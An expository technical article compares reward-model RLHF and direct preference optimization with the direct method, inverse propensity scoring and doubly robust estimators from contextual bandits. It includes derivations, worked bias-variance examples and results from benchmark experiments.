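# Reward models and direct preference optimization compared with the direct method and propensity weighting

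## What are the two bandit estimators and the two ways of training on preferences?

The last stage of training a large language model commonly uses human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they chose. Two methods are well known. Reward-model training, which many papers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a second model that scores answers and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons in a single stage, with no separate scoring model.

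Research on contextual bandits, an older field that deals with recommendation, advertising and medical treatment, has a similar-looking pair of methods for learning from past records. The direct method models the reward. Inverse propensity scoring, or propensity weighting, reweights the recorded outcomes and goes back to a 1952 paper on survey sampling by Horvitz and Thompson. Statisticians know a good deal about how each method fails, and if the two pairs of methods match, that knowledge also applies to language models.

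### Learning from a log of clicks

A streaming service recommends one title to each visitor on its homepage, similar to the running example in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026). For each visit, the service logs a context $x$ (what it knows about the visitor), an action $a$ (the title it recommends) and a reward $r$ (1 if the visitor streams the title, 0 otherwise). The log doesn't show whether the visitor would have streamed a different title. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes the same gap in other fields. A website's operator learns whether a visitor clicked the ad on the page, and a doctor learns how a patient fared on one treatment, but neither learns what would have happened with the alternatives.

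A contextual bandit formalizes this problem. In each round, a context arrives from a fixed distribution, the system chooses one action, and it observes only that action's reward. Unlike in general reinforcement learning, actions do not affect later contexts.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ of each action in each context. The logging policy $\pi_0$ is the one that produced the log, and the propensity $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ is the probability with which it chose a given action. The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn:

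$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r\,].$$

Off-policy evaluation estimates $V(\pi)$ for a given policy from data that another policy produced. Policy optimization looks for the policy with the highest value. The problems are separate, but optimization relies on evaluation, and Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, expect better evaluation to lead generally to better optimization. The service can do both without trying each new policy on real users, which is slow and expensive.

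The plain average of the logged rewards estimates only the value of the old policy. Suppose that for one kind of visitor the service shows film A on 90% of visits and film B on 10%. Over 1,000 visits, A gets 900 showings and 90 streams, and B gets 100 showings and 20 streams. The average of 0.11 streams per visit reflects this mix of films. There are two ways to correct it to estimate the value of a policy that shows B on 80% of visits.

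The direct method (DM) fits a model $\hat r(x,a)$ of the expected reward and averages its predictions over the actions that the new policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

The direct method does not use the propensities, but it needs an accurate model of the reward, especially for the actions the new policy chooses most often. In the example, the fitted rates are 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, so the estimate is $0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.20 = 0.18$.

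Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) keeps the logged rewards and multiplies each one by an importance weight, the new policy's probability of the action divided by its propensity:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

Propensity weighting requires the propensities but no model of the reward. Each stream of A counts for $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.22$ and each stream of B for $0.8/0.1 = 8$. The weighted total over 1,000 visits is 180, which is again 0.18 per visit.

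The two answers agree in this small example because a table of two rates involves no modelling assumption and the logged proportions match the propensities exactly. With thousands of titles and visitors who all differ, nobody can tabulate the rates, so a reward model has to generalize from some cases to others. Where it generalizes badly, the direct method is biased. The typical problem with IPS is variance. Even in the small example, 20 streams of B account for 160 of the 180 weighted streams, so a few more or fewer would change the estimate a lot.

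Both formulas are in current use for recommender systems, and *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) gives them in essentially this form. IPS also requires overlap, or common support, which means that the logging policy must give some probability to every action that the new policy may take. If the service never showed film C, there is no logged stream of C to reweight. The direct method will still produce a number for C, but only by extrapolating from other films. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats the condition as a limit on both kinds of estimator, because a low-bias estimate is possible only for actions that the logging policy has explored enough.

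Each estimator also gives a way of learning a policy. *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at an advertising company. With the direct method, engineers fit a reward model by supervised learning and then show whatever it scores highest. With IPS, they search a family of policies for the one with the highest IPS estimate, without fitting a reward model. The choice between these two learning methods resembles the choice between the two ways of training language models on preferences more closely than the choice between the two estimators does.

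### A prompt and a whole response as one round

A language model is a bandit policy in the sense above, with the prompt as the context $x$ and the complete response as the action $y$. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities over the response's tokens is $\pi(y \mid x)$.

Treating the whole response as one action, rather than counting each token as a separate action, suits ordinary preference training because people judge the finished response and nothing outside the model intervenes between tokens. ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL* concludes from this that RLHF is at most reinforcement learning with a single step and an immediate reward, which is a contextual bandit. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) sets up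 the whole problem this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, reports that many methods make the same simplification and treat prompts as independent of each other. This simplification would not suit a long conversation in which each reply shapes the next prompt, or an agent whose actions change what it sees later.

The fit is good, but the number of actions is very different. Dudík and colleagues consider a finite and typically not too large set of actions, whereas the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. No computer can compute the direct method's inner sum over all of them, so in practice one samples responses from the policy and averages their predicted rewards.

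### From preference pairs to a reward model

A language model's log seldom contains clicks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, describes the standard procedure, in which a model produces two responses to the same prompt and a human labeler picks the better one. The winner is written $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. The two responses can also come from different models. Liu and colleagues give an example from the public dataset PRISM, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is and prefers GPT-4's answer, Cyril Ramaphosa, to Flan-T5-XXL's, Jacob Zuma. The logging policy in PRISM is a mixture of several models.

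To get from choices to rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%.

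Reward-model training begins by fitting a network $r_\phi$ to the pairs by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is a classification loss, and it is small when the network scores the winner clearly higher than the loser. The network is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

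The second stage trains the policy to earn a high score without moving too far from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual optimizer is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly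 samples new responses from the policy, scores them with $r_\phi$ and adjusts the policy.

### From the same objective to DPO

DPO starts from that penalized objective and removes the reward model by algebra. The derivation has four steps.

The first is to find the best policy in closed form. For a single prompt and any reward function $r$, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

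Now define a new policy by

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimize equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when its two arguments are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled according to its reward, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the scaling sharper. The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

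The second step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Third, the normalizer cancels. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

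The last step substitutes this difference into the Bradley-Terry model, puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and fits it by maximum likelihood. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

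The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $r_\phi$ replaced by the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Training needs only the stored pairs and the probabilities that the two policies assign to the responses in them, so it requires no sampling.

According to Azar and colleagues, the two methods have exactly the same optimal policy when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model reaches the optimum of its own loss. The first step of the derivation also assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution, while a real network can represent only some of them. Training on finite data with finite networks meets none of these conditions exactly, so the two methods can produce different policies in practice even though they share an objective in theory.

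### The proposed correspondence

One hypothesis is that training a reward model for a language model is analogous to using the direct method for a recommender, and that DPO is analogous to propensity weighting.

The formulas show that reward-model training resembles the direct method. Both fit a reward function to logged data and then average its predictions over what the new policy would do. The comparison of DPO with IPS rests on two similarities. Neither uses a separate reward model, and both divide the new policy's probability of a logged response by another policy's. If both comparisons held, one would expect reward-model training to suffer mainly from bias and DPO mainly from variance.

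The denominators in IPS and DPO can differ, because IPS divides by the logging policy, which generated the data, while DPO divides by a reference policy that the person running the training chooses. Rafailov and colleagues make the two policies the same when they can, by using the model that generated the responses as the reference. When that model is not available, they train a substitute on the winning responses to reduce the mismatch. Azar and colleagues use different symbols for the two policies throughout, and the DPO loss does not require them to be equal.

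Several researchers have drawn parallels of this sort, though not all the same one. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) ask whether past human judgments can show how well a new language model would perform. In their data, a logging policy produces a ranked list of responses and a human reorders it. The reward is 1 if the human leaves the first response in first place, and a policy's value is the probability of that happening. They define a direct-method estimator and an IPS estimator for this value, and they describe fitting the direct-method estimator as analogous to learning the reward model in RLHF. This supports the half of the hypothesis about reward models. Their account of DPO doesn't support the other half, because they describe DPO as a reward model rewritten in terms of the policy.

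Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, come closer to the full correspondence. They estimate the probability that a response from a new policy beats one from the policy that generated the data. Their direct-method estimator predicts the outcome of such contests with a fitted preference model. Their importance-sampling estimator looks only at the recorded winners, and with $\pi_0$ for the policy that generated the data it comes to

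$$\hat p_{\mathrm{IS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}.$$

A policy identical to $\pi_0$ scores exactly one half, as it should, and a policy scores higher if it puts more probability on responses that won. Xu and colleagues liken the reward function to the outcome model of causal inference and the reference policy to the propensity model, and observe that PPO-based training is sensitive to errors in the reward while DPO is sensitive to errors in the reference policy. However, they define the reference policy as the one that generated the data, so they assume away the difficulty about denominators. They also class DPO with the reward-based methods, because it relies on the Bradley-Terry model as much as PPO-based training does.

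A third group comes from causal inference. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, address the problem that readers choose what they read. People who use hate speech are more likely both to seek it out and to rate it well, so a model that learns from such ratings may learn that hateful text pleases readers in general. They therefore use data from experiments that assign texts to readers at random, and weight each outcome by the new model's probability of the text divided by the probability of its assignment. This is the IPS formula with texts as actions, and it requires the same overlap condition. The method is literally propensity weighting of a language model's outputs, but it is their own, and they present DPO as a separate technique for a different kind of data.

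A click is an absolute measurement: the visitor streamed the film or did not, whatever else was in the catalogue. The ratings and upvotes that Lin and colleagues use are also absolute. A preference is relative, because it only compares responses. If one adds five points to the reward of every response to a given prompt, the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choices as before, so no number of pairs can reveal the original level. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it does no harm in training. In evaluation, however, the streaming service can estimate that a policy would earn 0.18 streams per visit, whereas preference pairs can at best establish how much more reward one policy earns than another on the same prompts.

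Bhargava and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both get round this by counting wins instead. Wins can be observed just as clicks can, so the two bandit formulas apply again with little change, but a policy's value then depends on its opponents. Recommenders also use relative losses. Gilotte and colleagues note that systems that display several products at once often train on comparisons between them, because whatever the products share, such as the visitor's general readiness to click, then cancels out, much as the normalizer does in DPO.

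## Why does a reward estimate bring bias and a propensity weight bring variance?

An estimate computed from a log can miss the true value because of bias or variance. An estimator has bias if its average over many possible logs differs from the true value, and variance if its result changes a lot from one log to the next. The mean squared error, the usual overall measure, is the squared bias plus the variance. In their 2011 paper, Dudík and colleagues derived the bias and variance of the direct method, IPS and a combination of the two, without assuming that either the reward model or the propensities are correct. One small example can illustrate all of their formulas.

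### One prompt with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A log contains many instances of each, and users marked every instance as a success (reward 1) or a failure (reward 0).

| Response | Logging policy | New policy | Importance weight | True success rate | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
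| C | 0.05 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The true value of the new policy is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.83$. The reward model is right about A and B but scores C at 0.6 instead of 0.9, so the direct method gives $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.59$, a bias of $-0.24$.

Checking this reward model against the log would reveal little wrong with it. For the logging policy, the direct method gives 0.52 where the truth is 0.535, because the model's error of 0.3 on C affects only 5% of the responses, compared with 80% under the new policy. Dudík and colleagues attribute the direct method's bias in general to fitting the reward model without knowing the new policy, so that the model may be accurate mainly on actions that the new policy seldom takes.

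In a log of 1,000 answers, the expected number of successes is 400 for A, 90 for B and 45 for C. IPS weights these to 50, 60 and 720, which total 830 and give the correct value of 0.83. But most of that total comes from the 45 successes for C, each of which adds 0.016 to the estimate. The number of successes for C varies from log to log with a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about $6.6 \times 0.016 \approx 0.10$. One log might easily give 0.73 and the next 0.93.

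The doubly robust (DR) estimator combines the two methods:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

The inner sum is the direct method's estimate. The rest is a correction that applies IPS to the reward model's errors on the log instead of to the rewards. In the example, C's logged rewards exceed its score by 0.3 on average, and C makes up 5% of the log and has a weight of 16. The correction averages $0.05 \times 16 \times 0.3 = 0.24$, which brings the estimate from 0.59 back to 0.83.

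### Bias when the models are wrong

Write $\bar r(x,a)$ for the true average reward of an action and $\hat\pi_0$ for the propensity that the analyst uses, which may differ from the true one. The analysis measures the two possible errors by

$$\Delta = \hat r - \bar r, \qquad \delta = 1 - \frac{\pi_0}{\hat\pi_0}.$$

The reward error $\Delta$ is a difference and the propensity error $\delta$ is relative. Both are zero when the corresponding model is right. For IPS, an action comes up in the log with probability $\pi_0$ and receives the weight $\pi/\hat\pi_0$, so its expected contribution is $\pi\,\bar r\,\pi_0/\hat\pi_0 = \pi\,\bar r\,(1-\delta)$ instead of $\pi\,\bar r$. The same calculation for the other two estimators gives

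$$\text{bias}_{\mathrm{DM}} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta], \qquad \text{bias}_{\mathrm{IPS}} = -\,\mathbb{E}[\bar r\,\delta], \qquad \text{bias}_{\mathrm{DR}} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\,\delta],$$

where the averages run over contexts and over the actions of the new policy. The 2011 paper proves this for new policies that always take one particular action in a given context. In their later extension, Dudík and colleagues prove it for policies that randomize, as a language model does.

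The DR bias is an average of products of the two errors, so it vanishes if either error is zero everywhere, which is why the method is called "doubly robust". When both errors are present, the outcome depends on their size. If the analyst believes the logging policy chose C with probability 0.10, but the true probability is 0.05, then $\delta = 0.5$ for C. IPS gives 0.47 on average and DR gives 0.71, which is closer to the true 0.83 than the direct method's 0.59. If the analyst instead believes the probability was 0.02, then $\delta = -1.5$. IPS now averages 1.91, an impossible success rate, and DR averages 1.19, which is further from the truth than the direct method. DR does worse here because it multiplies the reward error by $\delta$, which exceeds one in absolute value whenever the assumed propensity is less than half the true one, an easy mistake to make for a rare response.

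Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, showed how large these errors can get in a related problem, estimating a population average when half of the outcomes are missing. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people each, with a true average of 210, and fitted an outcome model and a propensity model that were both moderately wrong. In a sample dataset, each wrong model's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of the right one. Regression alone, the equivalent of the direct method, had a root mean squared error of 1.7, compared with 12.1 for a form of IPS and 157 for the standard DR estimator. A few very large weights caused much of the error, but DR's median error was also larger than regression's, at 5.3 compared with 1.2. When one of the two models was right, DR's root mean squared error was below 2.

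### Where the variance comes from

Suppose now that the propensities are correct, so that $\delta = 0$ and both IPS and DR are unbiased. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, write the variance of DR in a compact form that also covers randomized policies. With $w = \pi/\pi_0$ for the importance weight and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the reward given the context and action, it is

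$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2\sigma^2]}_{\text{reward noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\bar r\mid x]\big)}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_0}(w\Delta)}_{\text{choice of action}}\Big).$$

IPS is DR with a reward model that scores everything zero, so its variance follows by setting $\Delta = -\bar r$.

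The reward-noise term exists because the same answer to the same prompt sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Weighting multiplies the variance of that noise by $w^2$, and no reward model can remove it. The context term comes from which prompts happened to be logged. It's zero in the example, which has a single prompt, but every estimator that averages over logged prompts has some version of it.

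The remaining term comes from randomness in which action the logging policy took, and it is the only term that differs between IPS and DR. For IPS, the weighted average reward $w\bar r$ is 0.06 for A, 0.4 for B and 14.4 for C, so the estimate depends heavily on how often C appears. For DR, the corresponding quantity $w\Delta$ is 0 for A and B and $-4.8$ for C. The variances for one logged answer are as follows.

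| | IPS | DR | DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward noise | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Context | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice of action | 9.71 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Total variance per answer | 10.88 | 2.27 | 0 |
| Standard deviation with 1,000 answers | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |

The reward-noise row is $0.0125 \times 0.25 + 0.0667 \times 0.24 + 12.8 \times 0.09$, where the first factor in each product is $\pi^2/\pi_0$ and the second is $\bar r(1-\bar r)$, the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1. The third product, for C, contributes 1.15 of the total 1.17.

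DR can improve on IPS even with a poor reward model. A model that scores every response 0.5 contains no information about which response is best, but using it in DR reduces the standard deviation from 0.104 to 0.056. The variance of IPS depends on the level of the rewards, so subtracting almost any sensible baseline reduces the variance.

The direct method's formula takes only the prompts from the log, not the logged answers or their rewards, so its variance in the 2011 paper is just the context term, with predicted rewards in place of true ones. The logging policy cannot affect this variance, assuming that the analyst fixed the reward model beforehand, for instance by fitting it on a separate part of the data. A poor logging policy still does harm, but it does so through $\Delta$, which causes bias.

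More data reduces variance but doesn't change the bias of a fixed reward model, so the better estimator depends on the size of the log. The direct method's squared bias is $0.24^2 = 0.0576$. With $n$ logged answers, the mean squared error of IPS is $10.88/n$, which falls below 0.0576 once $n$ exceeds about 190. The error of DR falls below 0.0576 at about 40 answers.

DR reduces variance, but its variance still depends on overlap. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) proves that DR's variance grows in proportion to the inverse of the propensity. If the logging policy had chosen C with probability 0.005 instead of 0.05, the standard deviation for 1,000 answers would be 0.34 for IPS and 0.15 for DR. Even with a perfect reward model, DR's would be 0.11. Practitioners therefore often limit the largest weights, which introduces some bias.

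Incorrect propensities can also inflate DR's variance, even when a correct reward model keeps its bias small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) tested this in a simulated problem with 16 successive decisions, where the weights multiply from step to step. DR had a root mean squared error of 0.76 with both models right. With the right reward model and wrong propensities, its bias was indistinguishable from zero, but its error was 6.4, close to the 7.9 with both models wrong. The direct method with the wrong reward model had an error of 0.41.

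### When the reward model learns from the same log

In the three-response example, the faulty reward model is unnecessary, because the average logged reward of each response could serve as its score. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) analyses this version of the direct method for problems with a small set of actions and no context. With enough data, its variance is approximately the reward-noise term divided by $n$, while the variance of IPS also includes the choice-of-action term. For 1,000 answers in the example, the standard deviation is about 0.034 for the direct method and 0.104 for IPS, and the direct method's bias is negligible.

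The result qualifies the usual view that the direct method has bias but little variance. When the analyst fits the reward model on the log, the direct method's variance depends on the logging policy, because the reward-noise term contains $\pi^2/\pi_0$. A response with few logged examples has an unreliable average. Modelling the reward also does not by itself create bias when each response has its own freely fitted score and enough examples. Li and colleagues point out that this direct method equals IPS with the observed frequencies in place of the true propensities. If C happens to appear 60 times instead of 50, its observed frequency rises and its weight falls, which cancels the chance variation in counts that adds variance to ordinary IPS.

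Simple averages stop working when most contexts occur only once, as with prompts. Wang and colleagues prove that if contexts practically never repeat and the rewards may follow any pattern within known limits, no estimator can beat the worst-case error of IPS and DR by more than a constant factor. This result concerns the most unfavourable reward function, and real ones are often smoother. In their experiments, the direct method sometimes had a much smaller error than DR, so they developed an estimator that uses the reward model wherever the weights are large.

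### Nine classification datasets

Testing the theory requires the true value of the new policy, which ordinary logs don't contain. Dudík and colleagues therefore built artificial logs from nine public classification datasets, in which each example has features and a correct class. They treated the features as the context and the predicted class as the action, with a loss of 0 for the correct class and 1 for any other. For each example, they drew one class uniformly at random and recorded only the loss for that class.

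The policy to evaluate was a classifier trained on one half of the data. Its true error rate was computed from the full labels of the other half. Those labels were then hidden at random, and the error rate was estimated with each method, 500 times over. A linear model fitted on the training half predicted the losses for the direct method and DR. The table gives the root mean squared errors of the estimates, except in its last two columns. Those come from a separate experiment on learning policies and give the average error rates of classifiers that a gradient-based algorithm learned from the artificial logs.

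| Dataset | Classes | Examples | IPS estimate | DR estimate | DM estimate | Learned with IPS | Learned with DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 6 | 214 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.147 | 67% | 50% |
| ecoli | 8 | 336 | 0.137 | 0.101 | 0.129 | 53% | 29% |
| vehicle | 4 | 846 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.281 | 40% | 32% |
| yeast | 10 | 1,484 | 0.099 | 0.076 | 0.193 | 73% | 53% |
| page-blocks | 5 | 5,473 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.063 | 9% | 8% |
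| optdigits | 10 | 5,620 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.175 | 64% | 9% |
| satimage | 6 | 6,435 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.174 | 40% | 17% |
| pendigits | 10 | 10,992 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.208 | 54% | 13% |
| letter | 26 | 20,000 | 0.049 | 0.030 | 0.213 | 93% | 61% |

The bias of IPS and DR was at most 0.007 on every dataset. The direct method's bias ranged from 0.063 to 0.281 and, as the theory predicts, equaled its total error to three decimals on each dataset. The 500 repetitions changed only which losses were visible, and the direct method does not use those losses, so it gave the same wrong estimate every time. It was biased because a linear function could not represent the losses well. Missing feedback can't explain the bias, because the linear model had been fitted with all labels visible, as the later paper makes clear.

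DR had a smaller error than IPS on seven datasets, tied on one and was slightly worse on one. The direct method beat IPS on the two smallest datasets, glass and ecoli, whose evaluation halves contained only about 107 and 168 examples. The direct method would also do better than IPS in the three-response example under these conditions.

For policy learning, each artificial log had to supply a loss for every class. The DR version filled in the hidden losses with the linear model's predictions and corrected the visible one. The IPS version filled in zeros and multiplied the visible loss by the number of classes. Over 30 runs, DR led to better classifiers than IPS on all nine datasets, both with the first algorithm and with a second based on decision trees. On optdigits, the tree-based error was 84% with IPS and 18% with DR. Some of this gap may come from how the experiment counted losses, because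 when the visible class was the correct one, IPS recorded a zero for every class and the learner gained nothing from that example.

The learning experiment leaves out the direct method, so it does not compare fitting a reward model with optimizing a weighted objective. The stated reason for the omission is that the direct method was significantly worse on all datasets in evaluation, but the reported figures for glass and ecoli do not quite support that.

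The experiments also did not test DR's protection against wrong propensities, because the propensities were uniform and known exactly, which made $\delta$ zero throughout. No dataset had more than 26 classes, so no importance weight exceeded 26. A language model's log can contain responses with far smaller propensities.

### Logs from working systems

A second test in the 2011 paper used records of about 3.9 million users of an internet portal and a sampling rule that favoured some users over others. On average, DR's error in estimating the mean number of visits was 13.6% lower than IPS's. The sampling was still simulated, and its probabilities were known.

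For the later paper, Dudík and colleagues used a log of 1.2 million search pages from July 2011, on which the system had randomly chosen whether a web link, a news item or a film came first. They used each estimator to estimate the value of the logging policy, so they could check the results against the plain average of the rewards. The direct method's estimate was 21% too high, with a standard deviation of only 1% across ten subsets. IPS was 0.5% too low and DR 2.6% too low, each with a standard deviation of about 4%. They attribute DR's small bias to imperfectly recorded propensities.

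Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, object that bandits made from classification data may not resemble real ones. They released logs from a Japanese fashion retailer that had run two recommendation policies side by side, one uniformly random and one that adapted to clicks. Researchers could then estimate the random policy's click rate from the adaptive policy's log and compare the estimate with the rate the random policy actually achieved. In the campaign that covered all 80 items, the true rate was 3.5 clicks per thousand. With 10,000 records, the direct method's error was 0.8 clicks per thousand, against 1.2 for DR and 1.9 for IPS. With 300,000 records, the direct method's error was 1.0, against 0.48 for DR and 0.49 for IPS.

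The other two campaigns, for men's and women's items, showed the same pattern more weakly. The direct method was the best of the three with the small sample, but DR did better with the large one. With the large sample, IPS also did better than the direct method in the women's campaign, but not in the men's. So the crossing that the formulas predict also appears with real propensities that vary between items, though the sample size at which it happens depends on the data.

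*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) makes the comparison missing from the 2011 learning experiment, using neural networks large enough to fit every logged example. Fitting a reward model and choosing its highest-scoring action gave better policies than an importance-weighted method that subtracted a constant baseline from each reward. The paper's explanation is that the weighted objective contains only the probability of the logged action, so a sufficiently flexible policy can raise that probability to one when the adjusted reward is positive and lower it to zero when it is negative. What the policy learns for a given context then depends on which action happened to be logged, which is a different problem from ordinary variance. A reward model fitted to the same example learns how good the logged action was, so it can give a mediocre action a mediocre score.

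## Is training with a reward model the same as the direct method?

Training with a reward model, like the direct method, uses a fitted model to score what the new policy would do. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the model replaces human raters because optimization needs scores for huge numbers of new responses, and collecting human ratings for them in real time would cost too much.

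Apart from the KL penalty, the second stage maximizes

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[r_\phi(x_i,y)\big],$$

which is the direct method's formula with $r_\phi$ as the reward model. In practice, as Nathan Lambert's online textbook on RLHF describes, an average over sampled responses replaces the exact expectation.

The direct method needs no propensities, so one can train a reward model on a mixed dataset such as PRISM without knowing how likely each model was to write its responses. Bhargava and colleagues see a related strength in the direct method, which is that it needs only samples from the new policy, not their probabilities.

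### Average reward and the chance of winning

The match is less exact when one looks at what each method averages. The direct-method estimator of Xu and colleagues uses a fitted preference model $\hat g(x,y,y')$, which predicts the probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$. It pits samples from the new policy against the two logged responses to each prompt:

$$\hat p_{\mathrm{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\hat g(x_i,y,y_i^{(a)})\big].$$

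The logged responses serve only as opponents here. The human's choice between them matters only through the fitting of $\hat g$.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\hat g(x,y,y')$ is $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y'))$. Without the logistic function $\sigma$, the estimator becomes the new policy's average predicted reward minus that of the logged responses. The logged responses' average does not depend on $\pi$, so maximizing the difference is the same as maximizing $\hat J(\pi)$. Training with a reward model therefore optimizes the preference version of the direct method, with the predicted log-odds of winning in place of the predicted probability.

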